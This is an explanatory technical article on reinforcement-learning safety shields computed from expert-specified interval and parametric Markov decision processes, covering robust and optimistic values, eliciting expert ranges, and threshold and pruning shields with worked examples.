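# Safety shields that start from expert-specified interval and parametric Markov decision processes

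## What is a shield, and what are interval and parametric models?

In reinforcement learning, a shield restricts a learning agent to actions with acceptable risk. To judge that risk, the shield needs a model of the environment, which usually gives the probability of each outcome for each action in each situation. Often nobody knows these probabilities exactly, but an engineer may know that a brake fails in between one and ten cases out of a thousand, which an interval Markov decision process can express, or that two failure rates depend on the same wind, which a parametric one can express. A shield can start from either kind of model before the agent has collected any data.

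### The agent and its environment

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent takes, the environment moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. Over many episodes, the agent looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible.

The standard model of the environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition function $P$, where $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. For each state and action, these probabilities add up to one. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément,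 2026) and the survey *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) both assume that there are finitely many states and actions and that time moves in steps.

A delivery robot at the kerb of a road has two actions, waiting and crossing. Waiting leaves it at the kerb. Crossing has a 99% probability of taking it to the far side, where it earns its reward, and a 1% probability of ending in a crash. These probabilities belong to the true MDP, the one that describes the actual environment, and the robot's designer does not know them. The designer has decided only that a crash risk above 5% is too high. Crossing is therefore acceptable, but nobody knows enough about the true probabilities to confirm this.

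An agent without prior knowledge learns what actions do by trying them, including those that end in a crash. One remedy is to subtract reward for every accident, but the agent may still learn to accept accidents if other rewards outweigh the penalty. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a simulated task with checkpoints close to a gravity well. Unshielded agents learned policies that were unsafe in 99.2% of episodes, despite a strong penalty for crashing. With an oracle shield (one computed from the true MDP, which only an experimenter can have), the figure was 4.5%.

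### Specifications, thresholds and shields

A shield enforces a safety specification, the simplest of which is "never reach an unsafe state". Researchers usually write specifications in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states, such as "at every step, no crash". *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings et al., 2026) uses the part of this logic in which every violation can be detected after finitely many steps. A standard construction turns any such formula into an automaton and combines it with the MDP. Some states of the combined model represent a violated specification, and the task is again to avoid them.

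When outcomes depend on chance, it may be impossible to rule out a violation, so the designer sets a safety threshold, the largest probability of a violation that they accept. The threshold also needs a time limit because, as Koenighofer and colleagues point out, an event with a small probability at every step will happen given unlimited time. A robot that crosses a hundred times, with a 1% chance of a crash each time, has about a 63% chance of crashing at least once. Probabilistic shields therefore often look only a fixed number of steps ahead. This number is called the horizon, and it might be the length of a mission or the life of a battery.

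A shield is a rule that gives, for each state, the actions the agent may take. Some shields replace a bad action after the agent chooses it (post-shielding). Most of the shields relevant here filter the list of actions before the agent chooses (pre-shielding), so the learning algorithm still selects among the permitted actions. Koenighofer and colleagues define an action as safe if, after it, the smallest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within the horizon is at most the threshold. "Smallest achievable" means assuming the most cautious behaviour from then on.

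Under that assumption, the total risk can exceed the threshold even when every decision obeys the rule. Suppose the robot has to cross again for each new delivery. After any crossing it could, in principle, wait forever, so the shield rates each crossing at 1% risk and permits it. After six crossings the accumulated risk is 5.9%, above the 5% threshold. Koenighofer and colleagues acknowledge this. The alternative, known as permissive policies, counts risks the agent has already run, but in their view it tends to be conservative and hard to compute. A 5% threshold can therefore apply to each decision or to the whole mission, depending on the kind of shield.

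### Probabilistic shields and the model they need

The earlier kind of shield, described in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), treats the environment as an opponent in a game and disables every action that could lead to an error state, however unlikely. It would never let the delivery robot cross, since a crash is possible.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, a paper that first circulated in 2018, introduced the probabilistic kind. They compute the risk of each action by model checking, an automatic technique for working out how probable it is that a model satisfies a formula, and block an action if its risk is too large compared with that of the safest action available. On the arcade game Pac-Man, in the smallest maze with one ghost, the agent won 4% of its training games without a shield and 84% with one.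 (In the largest maze, with four ghosts, it won none either way, though its scores were much better with the shield.)

Their rule is relative. It multiplies an action's risk by a factor between 0 and 1, and allows the action if the result does not exceed the lowest risk among the available actions. This suits situations where every option is dangerous, but at the kerb waiting has a risk of zero, so any positive factor would rule out crossing. The robot needs an absolute limit, which Koenighofer and colleagues use. They tried it on a simulated drone among buildings, with a 5% chance at each step that wind would push the drone off course. The shields with thresholds of 3% and 5% led to faster learning and higher reward than no shield or a shield that tolerated no risk.

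A shield's guarantees depend on the transition probabilities in its model. Jansen and colleagues write that the validity of their results depends only on the quality of the model, so the results hold if the model is accurate and may not if it isn't. In their experiments, they modelled the ghosts' behaviour by counting moves in small practice mazes, and the shield treated the observed frequencies as exact. Later papers state more directly that exact probabilities are seldom available. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes knowledge of the safety-relevant dynamics as a strong assumption that most shielding methods make. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption generally unrealistic. A single estimate from data does not solve the problem, because it has a statistical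 error that the shield does not account for. The delivery robot's shield permits crossing if the designer guesses 1% and forbids it if the designer guesses 6%, but the model does not record how well founded either guess is.

### Interval, parametric and robust MDPs

An interval MDP replaces each transition probability with a lower and an upper bound. If an expert in road traffic puts the robot's crash risk at between 0.5% and 10% per crossing, the interval for a crash is [0.005, 0.10] and the interval for reaching the far side is [0.90, 0.995]. The model represents every MDP whose probabilities lie within the bounds and add up to one, including the true MDP, with its 1% crash risk. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) also requires each transition either to be impossible, with both bounds at zero, or to have a lower bound above zero. The expert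 must therefore know which transitions are possible, which is the graph of the MDP, even when the probabilities are vague. Other definitions omit this condition, but it makes the standard calculations work.

In a parametric MDP, transition probabilities are written as formulas with unknowns, and several transitions may share an unknown. In Koenighofer and colleagues' drone example, a drone flying north from a certain cell next to a building arrives safely with probability $p$, and with probability $1-p$ the wind carries it into the wall. The same probabilities apply in the neighbouring cell, but there the wind carries the drone into free air. An expert who bounds $p$ between 0.90 and 0.98 therefore bounds the probabilities in both cells, and what happens to the drone in the harmless cell is also evidence about the dangerous one. Formulas can also express less trivial relationships, as in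 one of Suilen and colleagues' examples, where one action's probability is always twice that of another.

Interval and parametric MDPs are both closely related to the robust MDP, the general class in which each state and action has an uncertainty set containing all the next-state distributions the model allows. With intervals, this set is a box restricted to points whose coordinates sum to one, but it can have other shapes. Suppose a crossing has three possible outcomes, with best estimates of 90% for reaching the far side, 8% for ending up back at the kerb and 2% for a crash. The uncertainty set could contain every distribution whose absolute differences from these estimates sum to at most 0.04. Since any probability one outcome gains must come from the others, at most 2 percentage points can move to the crash, so its worst-case risk is 4%. An uncertainty set can also be a short list of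 distributions, such as one for dry roads and one for ice.

A parametric MDP with bounds on its parameters also describes a set of MDPs, but it is often used to solve a different problem. Suilen and colleagues note that the usual problem for parametric models is to find parameter values under which every policy meets the specification. For a robust MDP, the task is to find one policy that does well under all values. Shielding is closer to the second problem, because the designer cannot choose the values of parameters such as wind.

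The two models also differ in rectangularity, the assumption that the worst case may be chosen separately for each state and action. Interval MDPs have this property by construction. Shared parameters violate it, because $p$ must have the same value in every cell that shares it. Rectangularity matters mainly for computation. For convex uncertainty sets and discounted rewards, Suilen and colleagues report that evaluating a fixed policy takes polynomial time with rectangularity and is NP-hard without it (no efficient general method is known for NP-hard problems). A designer can always convert a parametric model to an interval one by giving each transition the range that its formula allows and ignoring the dependence between transitions. The resulting model contains every MDP in the parametric one, along with others that the expert had ruled out.

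### The robust and the optimistic value

When a model describes many MDPs, the risk of an action can differ between them. Brorholt and colleagues give the example of an action that leads to an unsafe state with a probability between 10% and 30%, in an application that tolerates 20%. The action is acceptable in some of the MDPs and too risky in others, so it is unclear whether the shield should allow it.

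There are two standard answers, and each corresponds to a value that one can compute. The robust value is the best safety probability the agent can secure when the uncertainty set is resolved against it:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{M}\ \Pr\nolimits_{\pi}^{M}(\text{safe}),$$

where $\pi$ ranges over policies and $M$ over the MDPs that the model contains. One can picture a game in which the agent picks actions and an adversary, whom the literature often calls "nature", picks the probabilities. The optimistic value has a second maximum where the minimum stands, as if nature were on the agent's side. (How a computer finds either value is a matter of working backwards from the unsafe states.)

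In the example, the robust value after the action is 70%, the optimistic value is 90%, and the threshold is 80%, so a robust shield blocks the action and an optimistic shield allows it. At the kerb, the expert's range is 0.5% to 10%. The worst case exceeds the 5% limit, so a robust shield keeps the robot waiting, although the true risk is a fifth of that limit. An optimistic shield lets the robot cross, but it would also do so if the true risk were 9%.

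If the true MDP lies within the bounds, the robust shield may forbid too much but never too little. This reduces its permissiveness, the number of available choices that a shield leaves to the agent. The optimistic shield may instead allow too much, and it is useful mainly for letting the agent learn. Neither shield provides any guarantee if the true MDP lies outside the bounds.

### From a first guess to a better shield

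In the full procedure, an expert supplies the graph and the initial bounds, and the designer computes a shield from them. The agent then acts under this shield while a program counts how often each action leads to each outcome. One of several statistical rules uses these counts to narrow the bounds, and the narrower bounds give a new shield. If records of a few hundred crossings narrowed the robot's range to, say, 0.5% to 4%, the robust shield would let it cross. But a robot that is forbidden to cross produces no records of crossings, so these must come from elsewhere or from deliberate exceptions to the shield.

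Brorholt and colleagues built a loop of this kind that, by default, computes a new estimate and a new shield after every 1,000 episodes. They gave it the graph but no expert knowledge of the probabilities, so their first shield is about as conservative as it can be. Their experiment therefore does not test starting from informed bounds.

### Where the models came from

Interval models are much older than shielding. In 1991 Bengt Jonsson and Kim Larsen published a theory of specifications for probabilistic processes, in which a specification gives a range of permitted probabilities and an implementation's probabilities must fall within it. These intervals represented the engineer's freedom to choose more than ignorance about the world. Artificial-intelligence researchers later studied much the same models under the name bounded-parameter MDPs.

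Robust decision-making followed in 2005, when Garud Iyengar and, independently, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui published methods for computing policies against the worst case. According to *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), these papers proved that dynamic programming, the step-by-step method for ordinary MDPs, still works when the uncertainty set is independent for each state and action. According to Suilen and colleagues, Iyengar also showed that, under the same independence, the best policy has the same value whether the worst-case probabilities stay fixed or can change at each visit to a state. A shield designer therefore need not decide whether the traffic has a fixed but unknown risk or one that drifts within the bounds.

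Most papers that compute shields directly on interval or robust MDPs are from 2026. Earlier, *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024) derived a shield for a continuous system with unknown dynamics from a data-based abstraction, and cited the work on bounded-parameter MDPs. Galesloot and colleagues build an interval MDP from a fixed dataset and apply a threshold to the worst-case probabilities. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues knew of only one earlier shield for robust MDPs, which worked on intervals and which they judged overly conservative. Their own shield tracks how much risk is still allowed, so that the limit holds for the whole run. Brorholt and colleagues then moved the estimation into training. All three papers estimate their intervals from samples, and many of these are PAC ("probably approximately correct") intervals, which contain the true probability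 with a stated confidence. None of the three starts from bounds given by a human expert, which have no such confidence unless the expert can supply one.

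## How does expert knowledge become an initial model?

Few experts could specify a complete model of an environment from memory. An engineer may know only which outcomes are possible, or may be confident about the probability range for one failure but not the others. Experts usually provide at least the graph of the MDP, which shows the possible transitions. They can add a minimum transition probability, ranges for individual transitions, formulas shared by several transitions, and a strength, which is the number of observations a judgement is worth. Default values fill in the rest.

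### The graph and the default intervals

Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, turn a graph into an initial interval MDP with three rules. An impossible transition gets probability 0, a certain transition gets probability 1, and every other transition gets the interval $[\varepsilon, 1-\varepsilon]$, with $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ in their experiments. For the delivery robot, waiting leads back to the kerb with probability 1, while crossing has two possible outcomes, each with the interval $[0.0001, 0.9999]$. The worst-case crash risk is therefore 99.99%, so a robust shield forbids crossing. An optimistic shield uses the lowest possible risk, 0.01%, and allows it. With these defaults, a robust shield behaves much like older, non-probabilistic shields, because the intervals allow almost all the probability to fall on the worst outcome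 of any action.

The graph alone can still settle some questions. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, replace chance with a player who simply picks the next state from those the graph allows. A hostile player gives a lower bound on the reward the agent can expect, and a friendly one gives an upper bound. Both bounds hold before anyone has collected any data, and Engelen and colleagues use them to discard actions that no optimal policy would take. (Their subject is improving a policy from a fixed dataset, not shielding.)

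Brorholt and colleagues say it is much more realistic to know the graph than the exact probabilities. This is easy to accept for their test environments, which have between 202 and 2,000 states and whose rules they mostly wrote themselves. It is a stronger claim for a physical robot, because the expert has to list every way each action can go wrong. The designer also has to specify which states are unsafe. Galesloot and colleagues also require a set of target states, because their specification is to reach a target without passing through an unsafe state.

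The default interval rules out very small probabilities, even though it seems to express complete ignorance. Suppose a robot stuck on a railway line has a probability of 0.00001 of freeing itself at each step. The default interval starts at 0.0001, ten times higher. Over 10,000 steps, the robot has a 63% chance of getting free in the model's worst case, but its true chance is under 10%. Suilen and colleagues don't require $\varepsilon$ to be smaller than the smallest true probability, because their update rule can later move an interval beyond its original ends, but this doesn't protect a shield computed before the interval moves.

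### A smallest possible probability

An expert who can't list every transition may still be able to give a lower bound, such as 0.01, on the probability of every transition that exists. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume in their experiments that either the graph of possible transitions or such a bound is available.

The bound matters because data alone can't show whether an outcome that has never been seen is impossible or just rare. If every possible outcome has a probability of at least 0.01, the chance of not seeing a given one in 459 tries is below 1%. After that many tries without seeing an outcome, the program can therefore treat it as impossible with 99% confidence. With a bound of 0.001, it needs about 4,600 tries. These counts apply to one outcome of one action in one state, and a guarantee for the whole model requires more tries.

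The smallest probability is hard for an expert to specify, because the rarest outcome is the one they are least likely to have seen. Knowing it also helps a robust shield little at first. With a smallest probability of 0.01, the worst-case crash risk of a crossing falls only from 99.99% to 99%.

### Ranges for single transitions

A range for a single transition can immediately change what the shield allows. The method of Suilen and colleagues accepts any initial interval model that respects the graph, so an expert can give ranges for a few critical transitions and leave the rest at the default. Some ranges can come from existing engineering standards. In *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023) point to the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, which grades safety functions by their probability of failing when needed. Level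 1 covers probabilities between 0.01 and 0.1, and level 2 covers those between 0.001 and 0.01, so a brake that fails between one and ten times in a thousand is at level 2.

The ranges for one action have to fit together, because the probabilities of its outcomes add up to one. If outcome $i$ has lower bound $l_i$ and upper bound $u_i$, at least one distribution satisfies all the bounds exactly when

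$$\sum_i l_i \le 1 \le \sum_i u_i ,$$

provided that no lower bound exceeds its own upper bound. Suppose an expert says that a crossing succeeds with a probability of at least 0.95, ends back at the kerb with at least 0.05 and ends in a crash with at least 0.01. These lower bounds add up to 1.01, so no distribution fits. If instead the upper bounds are 0.88, 0.05 and 0.03, they add up to 0.96 and 4% of the probability has nowhere to go. Perhaps the ranges are too narrow, or perhaps the expert forgot an outcome, such as stalling in the middle of the road. A program can detect either problem but can't tell which of the numbers is wrong.

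Suilen and colleagues prove that if the initial intervals contain a valid distribution, the intervals still contain one after every update with their Bayesian rule, so this only needs to be checked at the start.

Bounds can pass this check and still include values that no distribution can attain. Take a crossing with only two outcomes, where the expert puts the crash risk between 0.001 and 0.10 and says nothing about success. The default for success is 0.0001 to 0.9999, but success must make up whatever the crash leaves over, so its real range is 0.90 to 0.999. In general, a program can tighten the bounds with

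$$u_i' = \min\Big(u_i,\ 1-\sum_{j\ne i} l_j\Big), \qquad l_i' = \max\Big(l_i,\ 1-\sum_{j\ne i} u_j\Big).$$

With three outcomes the effect is harder to see. Suppose an expert gives the far side a range of 0.85 to 0.95, the kerb 0.03 to 0.10 and the crash 0.001 to 0.20. The first two outcomes together need a probability of at least 0.88, so the crash probability can be at most 0.12, well below the expert's stated limit of 0.20. It makes sense to show the expert this implied limit, since they may prefer to correct one of the other ranges.

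Tightening doesn't change the robust value, as long as the algorithm considers only distributions that add up to one, but it can change how a program handles new data. For example, a crash frequency of 15% lies inside the stated range but outside the tightened one, so it causes a prior-data conflict at the crash's upper bound only after tightening.

Some methods do not use an expert's range. Galesloot and colleagues compute PAC intervals by taking an estimate from the data and adding a margin that depends on the number of samples. With very few samples, the interval covers almost every probability, regardless of the expert's range. Linearly updating intervals (LUI), the Bayesian rule that Suilen and colleagues propose, start from a prior interval, so they can use the expert's range.

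### Formulas with shared parameters

Asking an expert for ranges one at a time soon becomes impractical. One of Suilen and colleagues' test environments is a slippery ten-by-ten grid with 1,450 transitions. The robot moves in the intended direction with probability 0.55 and in each of the three other directions with probability 0.15. An expert filling in an interval model of this grid would have to give the same answer to hundreds of questions.

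In a parametric model, the expert writes $q$ for the probability of slipping in each wrong direction and $1-3q$ for the probability of moving as intended, and then bounds $q$ once. If $q$ lies between 0.10 and 0.20, the intended move has a probability between 0.40 and 0.70 in every cell. The probabilities add up to one for every value of $q$, so the expert has no separate ranges to reconcile.

The bounds on a parameter must meet other conditions. Engelen and colleagues use polynomial formulas and admit only "graph-preserving" parameter values. At these values, the formulas for each action add up to 1, each gives a number between 0 and 1, and none gives 0 unless the formula itself is 0. In the grid, $q$ must therefore lie strictly between 0 and 1/3. At 1/3, the robot could never move as intended, so the model would lose a transition that the expert declared possible.

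An expert can also say that two actions have the same probabilities without saying what those probabilities are. Engelen and colleagues give the robotics example of a component that fails with the same probability in several configurations of the machine. Their estimator compares only the formulas attached to the actions and pools the data from actions whose formulas match. This may suit experts who understand a mechanism well but have never measured it. If the expert is wrong about the equality, though, the program mixes data from different processes.

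### The strength of a judgement

Two experts can give the same range based on very different amounts of experience. The LUI method gives each prior interval a strength, which is a second interval with the smallest and largest number of samples the prior counts as. The default in Suilen and colleagues is 5 to 10, so a hundred real observations easily outweigh the prior. An engineer who has watched several hundred crossings might choose a strength in the hundreds.

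While the data agree with the prior, a high strength also slows the narrowing of the interval, so strength is not the same as confidence that the range is right. For example, suppose the range is 0.001 to 0.10 and 100 observations fit it. With a strength of 10, the width falls from 0.099 to 0.009, but with a strength of 500 it falls only to about 0.083. An expert who is certain of a wide range, and therefore asks for a high strength, keeps the shield cautious for longer. They probably meant that the truth lies somewhere in the range and that the data should decide where, which calls for a low strength.

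Suilen and colleagues tried several strengths on the slippery grid, found little difference, and concluded that their method is not very sensitive to small changes in the prior. This finding may not hold for an expert who gives a narrow range and a strength in the hundreds, because the prior could then dominate for a long time.

### Asking experts for ranges

Zhao and colleagues name two existing ways of obtaining prior knowledge. In the Delphi method, several experts answer the same questions separately and anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and may then revise their own over further rounds. Anonymity makes the experts less likely to defer to a senior colleague's estimate. In reference class forecasting, the expert first looks up how often the event occurred in a group of similar past cases, then adjusts for what is special about the current case. For the delivery robot,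 the reference class might be crossings by other robots of similar speed on comparable roads.

Neither technique produces an interval MDP by itself. For example, a Delphi panel may end with three experts who estimate a failure rate at 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 per hour. The designer can preserve this disagreement by using the range from 0.01 to 0.03 instead of the average, which would hide it.

The designer also has to decide what the ends of a range mean. An expert may intend them as absolute limits or as limits that hold with, for example, 90% confidence. A robust shield treats them as absolute. If an expert gives ranges for fifty independent transitions, with a justified 90% confidence in each, the chance that all fifty ranges contain their true values is only about 0.5%.

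### From partial statements to intervals

Standard Bayesian statistics requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible value of the unknown quantity, and few experts have one in mind. Zhao and colleagues developed two estimators that need less prior information and return intervals. Their models are interval continuous-time Markov chains, in which each transition has a rate per unit of time and no agent chooses actions. A designer can convert such a rate $\lambda$ to a probability for use in an MDP with steps of length $d$. If nothing else can happen first, the event occurs within a step with probability $1-e^{-\lambda d}$.

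One estimator is for events that occur regularly, such as a failed attempt at a routine task. The expert gives a rate $\lambda_0$ and the amount of observation time $t_0$ that this judgement is worth. If the event then occurs $n$ times during a time $t$, the new estimate is a weighted average of the expert's rate and the observed one:

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}\,\lambda_0+\frac{t}{t_0+t}\cdot\frac{n}{t}.$$

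Zhao and colleagues let both of the expert's numbers be ranges, to represent disagreement between experts or doubt about the environment, and derive the smallest and largest estimates that can result. Suppose the panel puts the failure rate between 0.01 and 0.03 per hour, and its judgement counts as much as 50 to 200 hours of observation. After two failures in 100 hours, the estimated rate lies between 0.013 and 0.027 per hour.

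The other estimator is for events that may never have occurred, which include most of the accidents a shield is meant to prevent. The expert divides the possible rates into bands and gives each band a probability. For example, they might be 90% sure that the rate of serious accidents is at most 0.001 per hour, and assign the other 10% to higher rates without specifying how it is distributed among them. Infinitely many prior distributions fit this statement. For each one, Bayes' rule gives an expected rate after a given time without an accident, and the estimator returns the lowest and highest of these expected rates.

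The supplement to Zhao and colleagues' paper gives simple formulas that bound the result. For the statement above, the upper bound is about 0.0051 per hour after 10 hours without an accident, 0.0015 after 100 hours and 0.0011 after 1,000 hours. Further accident-free running barely lowers the bound, because one of the priors that fit the expert's statement puts the whole 90% at exactly 0.001, and the highest expected rate can never fall below that. An expert who believes that the rate may be far lower should therefore add a lower band. With only two bands, the lower end of the interval is zero, which the interval MDPs of Suilen and colleagues don't allow for a possible transition. The designer has to replace the zero with a small positive number or ask for a third band.

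Zhao and colleagues call these intervals robust, meaning that they contain the true rate. The expert's statement alone can't guarantee this, because it leaves a 10% chance that the rate exceeds 0.001. If the rate is in fact 0.01 per hour, there is a 37% chance of 100 hours without an accident, after which the upper bound is 0.0015 and the true rate is almost seven times higher. The interval covers the expected rates under all the priors that fit the statement, but not necessarily every rate that the statement allows. A robust shield built on such an interval therefore has weaker guarantees than one built on absolute limits, even if the expert made no mistake.

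The case study is a simulated underwater robot that inspects six mooring chains in an offshore wind farm and cleans them where marine growth hides the surface. A cleaning attempt can succeed, fail or cause catastrophic damage. The robot may attempt cleaning only if the probability of a catastrophic failure during the mission stays within 5% and the expected energy use within the remaining battery energy. Among the plans that meet both conditions, it picks one that cleans the most chains. It recomputes the intervals before every attempt, using the estimator for regular events for failed attempts and the estimator for unobserved events for damage and successful cleaning.

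For the damage rate, Zhao and colleagues assigned about 88% probability to values below roughly $10^{-8}$, about 10% to values between that and roughly $10^{-7}$, and the remaining 2% to higher values. They set these numbers themselves, with small random variations, and report no interviews with marine engineers. In the run they describe, all plans were acceptable when the robot first tried to clean the third chain. After one failure, the plan with the most cleaning was no longer acceptable. After a second, two more plans became unacceptable, and the third attempt succeeded. In a case with more failures, described in the supplement, the interval for the probability of completing the mission safely widened after each one. By the fourth attempt it extended below the required 95%, no acceptable plan remained, and the robot skipped the chain.

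The robot's rule resembles a robust shield, since it withholds an action when an interval no longer meets a safety threshold. But the robot chooses between a few fixed plans, does not use reinforcement learning, and was demonstrated in simulation. The demonstration shows that the robot can make such decisions from the kind of partial statements an expert might give, but not how good real experts' statements would be.

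### The missing experiments with real experts

A search of papers from 2025 onwards found no shield that starts from intervals given by real experts. By default, Brorholt and colleagues use LUI, which could accept an expert's ranges, but they keep the prior strength at 5 to 10 and leave varying the priors to future research. In work outside shielding, Suilen and colleagues also started their experiments from the default intervals, although their method allows informed ones.

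Nobody has therefore directly measured how many samples an expert's ranges would save, or how many accidents they would prevent during training. The obstacle doesn't seem technical, because an informed interval goes into the same place in the program as the default one. The experiment would need an environment whose true probabilities are known to the experimenter but not to the experts, so that the experts' shield could be compared with both the default shield and the oracle shield. The usual test environments, invented grid worlds, are poorly suited to this because nobody has practical experience of how often a robot slips in them.

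## How is a shield computed from the worst case within the bounds?

To turn bounds into a shield, a program first calculates each action's worst-case risk, working backwards from the unsafe states. It then applies a rule that converts these risks into lists of permitted actions. Published shields share the backward calculation but use different rules, and the rule determines whether the designer's limit holds for each decision or for a whole episode.

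### The robust Bellman equation

Let $\beta(s)$ be the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can secure from state $s$ when the model's probabilities turn out as badly as the bounds permit. In an unsafe state, $\beta(s)=1$. In every other state,

$$\beta(s)=\min_{a}\ \max_{\mu\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}\mu(s')\,\beta(s'),$$

where $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the uncertainty set for action $a$ in state $s$. This is the robust version of the Bellman equation, the standard recursion for MDPs. The maximum finds the worst distribution for each action, and the minimum then finds the action with the mildest worst case. Subtracting $\beta(s)$ from 1 gives the robust value. For the optimistic value, one replaces the maximum with a minimum.

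For a horizon of $h$ steps, the program sets $\beta$ to zero in all safe states and applies the right-hand side $h$ times. Without a horizon, it repeats the step until the numbers barely change. Stopping early can then underestimate the true worst-case risk, because the numbers rise towards it from below. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of crashing every minute and no way to avoid it. It will crash eventually, but after ten repetitions the program's estimate of the risk is only 9.6%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore accept an estimate only if one more application of the step doesn't raise it in any state, which guarantees that the estimate is not below the true worst-case risk. The 9.6% fails this test, since another application gives 10.5%.

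### Finding the worst distribution

For intervals, the inner maximum has a simple solution. Take a crossing with three outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability interval | Safety value afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 0.01 to 0.10 | 0 |
| Stall in the road, retry | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Far side | 0.5 to 0.7 | 1 |

The program gives every outcome its lower bound. These add up to 0.71, which leaves 0.29 to hand out. The crash is the worst outcome, so it takes as much as its upper bound permits, another 0.09. Stalling is the next worst and takes the remaining 0.20, which brings it to 0.40. The far side stays at 0.50. The robust value of the crossing is therefore

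$$0.10\times 0+0.40\times 0.8+0.50\times 1=0.82.$$

For the optimistic value, the program serves the best outcome first. The far side rises to 0.70, stalling takes the last 0.09 and ends at 0.29, and the crash stays at 0.01:

$$0.01\times 0+0.29\times 0.8+0.70\times 1=0.932.$$

Moving one percentage point of probability from reaching the far side to stalling lowers the safety value by 0.002, while moving it to crashing lowers the value by 0.01. An adversary with a limited amount of probability to distribute therefore lowers the safety value most by assigning as much as the bounds allow to the worst outcomes first.

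The order depends on the current safety values, so the program has to sort the outcomes again whenever these change. A short horizon can make an action look safer than it is. With a horizon of one step, stalling counts as being as safe as reaching the far side, because a stalled robot hasn't crashed yet, and the robust value is 0.90. The value falls to 0.82 only when the horizon is long enough to include what can happen to the robot after it stalls.

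*Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, by Robert Reed and Morteza Lahijanian, uses this sorting method. Galesloot and colleagues mention a bisection method for the same step and note that the model checkers PRISM and Storm already handle interval models.

### The threshold shield

The simplest rule looks at one action at a time. Let $q_h(s,a)$ be the robust probability of staying safe for $h$ steps if the agent takes action $a$ now and the safest actions afterwards. Brorholt and colleagues allow the actions

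$$\{a : q_h(s,a)\ge 1-\theta\},$$

where $\theta$ is the safety threshold. At $\theta=0.10$, the robust shield blocks the three-outcome crossing, whose worst-case risk is 18%, and the optimistic shield allows it, since the best-case risk is 6.8%.

When no action in a state meets the threshold, the shield allows every action whose safety probability is within a margin $\kappa$ of the safest action's, so the agent always has at least one allowed action. Galesloot and colleagues use the same fallback, with margins between 0.01 and 0.05 in their experiments.

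An agent can reach such a state by taking a permitted action. At $\theta=0.19$, the shield requires a safety probability of at least 0.81, so it permits the crossing, which has a probability of 0.82. If the robot then stalls, its safest action has a probability of only 0.80, and with $\kappa=0.05$ the fallback also permits an action with 0.75. If the agent always picks that action, the crossing's worst-case safety probability is $0.50+0.40\times0.75=0.80$, below the required 0.81.

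Galesloot and colleagues avoid this problem in their theorem by assuming that every state has an action that meets the threshold. They prove that every allowed action also meets the threshold in the true MDP, with the same confidence as the intervals. The guarantee covers only single decisions, so risk can still build up over an episode, as it did in the delivery robot's repeated crossings.

The same happens to a robot that crosses only two roads. At each road it can take a footbridge, which is slow but risk-free, or cross at street level, where the expert puts the crash risk between 0.5% and 3%. The limit is 5%. A threshold shield allows the robot to cross at street level both times, because at each road the worst-case risk is 3% if the robot uses footbridges from then on. But crossing at street level twice has a worst-case risk of $1-0.97^2=5.91\%$, which is above the limit.

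Brorholt and colleagues accept this because a shield that ignores past risk needs no memory, which keeps the computation manageable. With the same limit, it also allows every action that a shield assuming worse later behaviour would allow.

### Pruning risky actions

Reed and Lahijanian instead assume that the agent will always take the riskiest permitted action. Their algorithm starts with all actions permitted and calculates the probability of a violation under this assumption, using the worst probabilities within the bounds. It removes every action whose risk reaches the limit, then restarts the calculation with the remaining ones. If it has removed all actions in a state, it puts the safest one back. When nothing more changes, the final probabilities show in which states the limit holds.

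In the two-road example, the algorithm keeps the street crossing at the second road, which has a worst-case risk of 3%. It removes the street crossing at the first road because the robot could then cross by street again, which would bring the worst-case risk to 5.91%. The robot must therefore take the footbridge at the first road but may choose freely at the second, and its risk is at most 3%.

This guarantee covers the whole episode from any state that meets the limit. It also covers agents that randomise or remember what they have done, as long as they choose from the permitted actions. If such an agent could exceed the limit, so could an agent with a fixed action for each state, and the algorithm has ruled that out.

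To test their shields on continuous systems, Reed and Lahijanian divided the state space into cells and estimated an interval for each transition between cells. They got these intervals from a neural network combined with Gaussian-process regression, a statistical method that attaches an error estimate to its predictions, and not from an expert. The intervals also had to cover random noise and the differences between points in the same cell. The limit was 5% throughout.

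Their smaller test used a two-dimensional system and 1,000 data points per action. It had three versions: an empty area that the agent must not leave, an area with obstacles, and one with a charging station that a wet agent may approach only after visiting a drying area or waiting three steps. They simulated each version from a million random starting points for 1,000 steps and found no violations. In the charging-station version, the shield also let the agent keep travelling between the charger and a reward zone.

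The larger test was a simulated Earth-observing satellite with 35 actions, such as pointing at the sun, sending data or photographing one of 32 targets. The model had 51,450 states, and the specification required the satellite to stay safe for the next two one-minute steps. The shield guaranteed this in 59.6% of the states, and in 20.4% it found no action it could certify. Computing the interval model took 17 hours, and computing the shield took less than five minutes. Reed and Lahijanian then simulated 1,000 satellites that picked actions at random for ten orbits. Without the shield, every satellite failed, usually because it ran out of power. With the shield, none failed.

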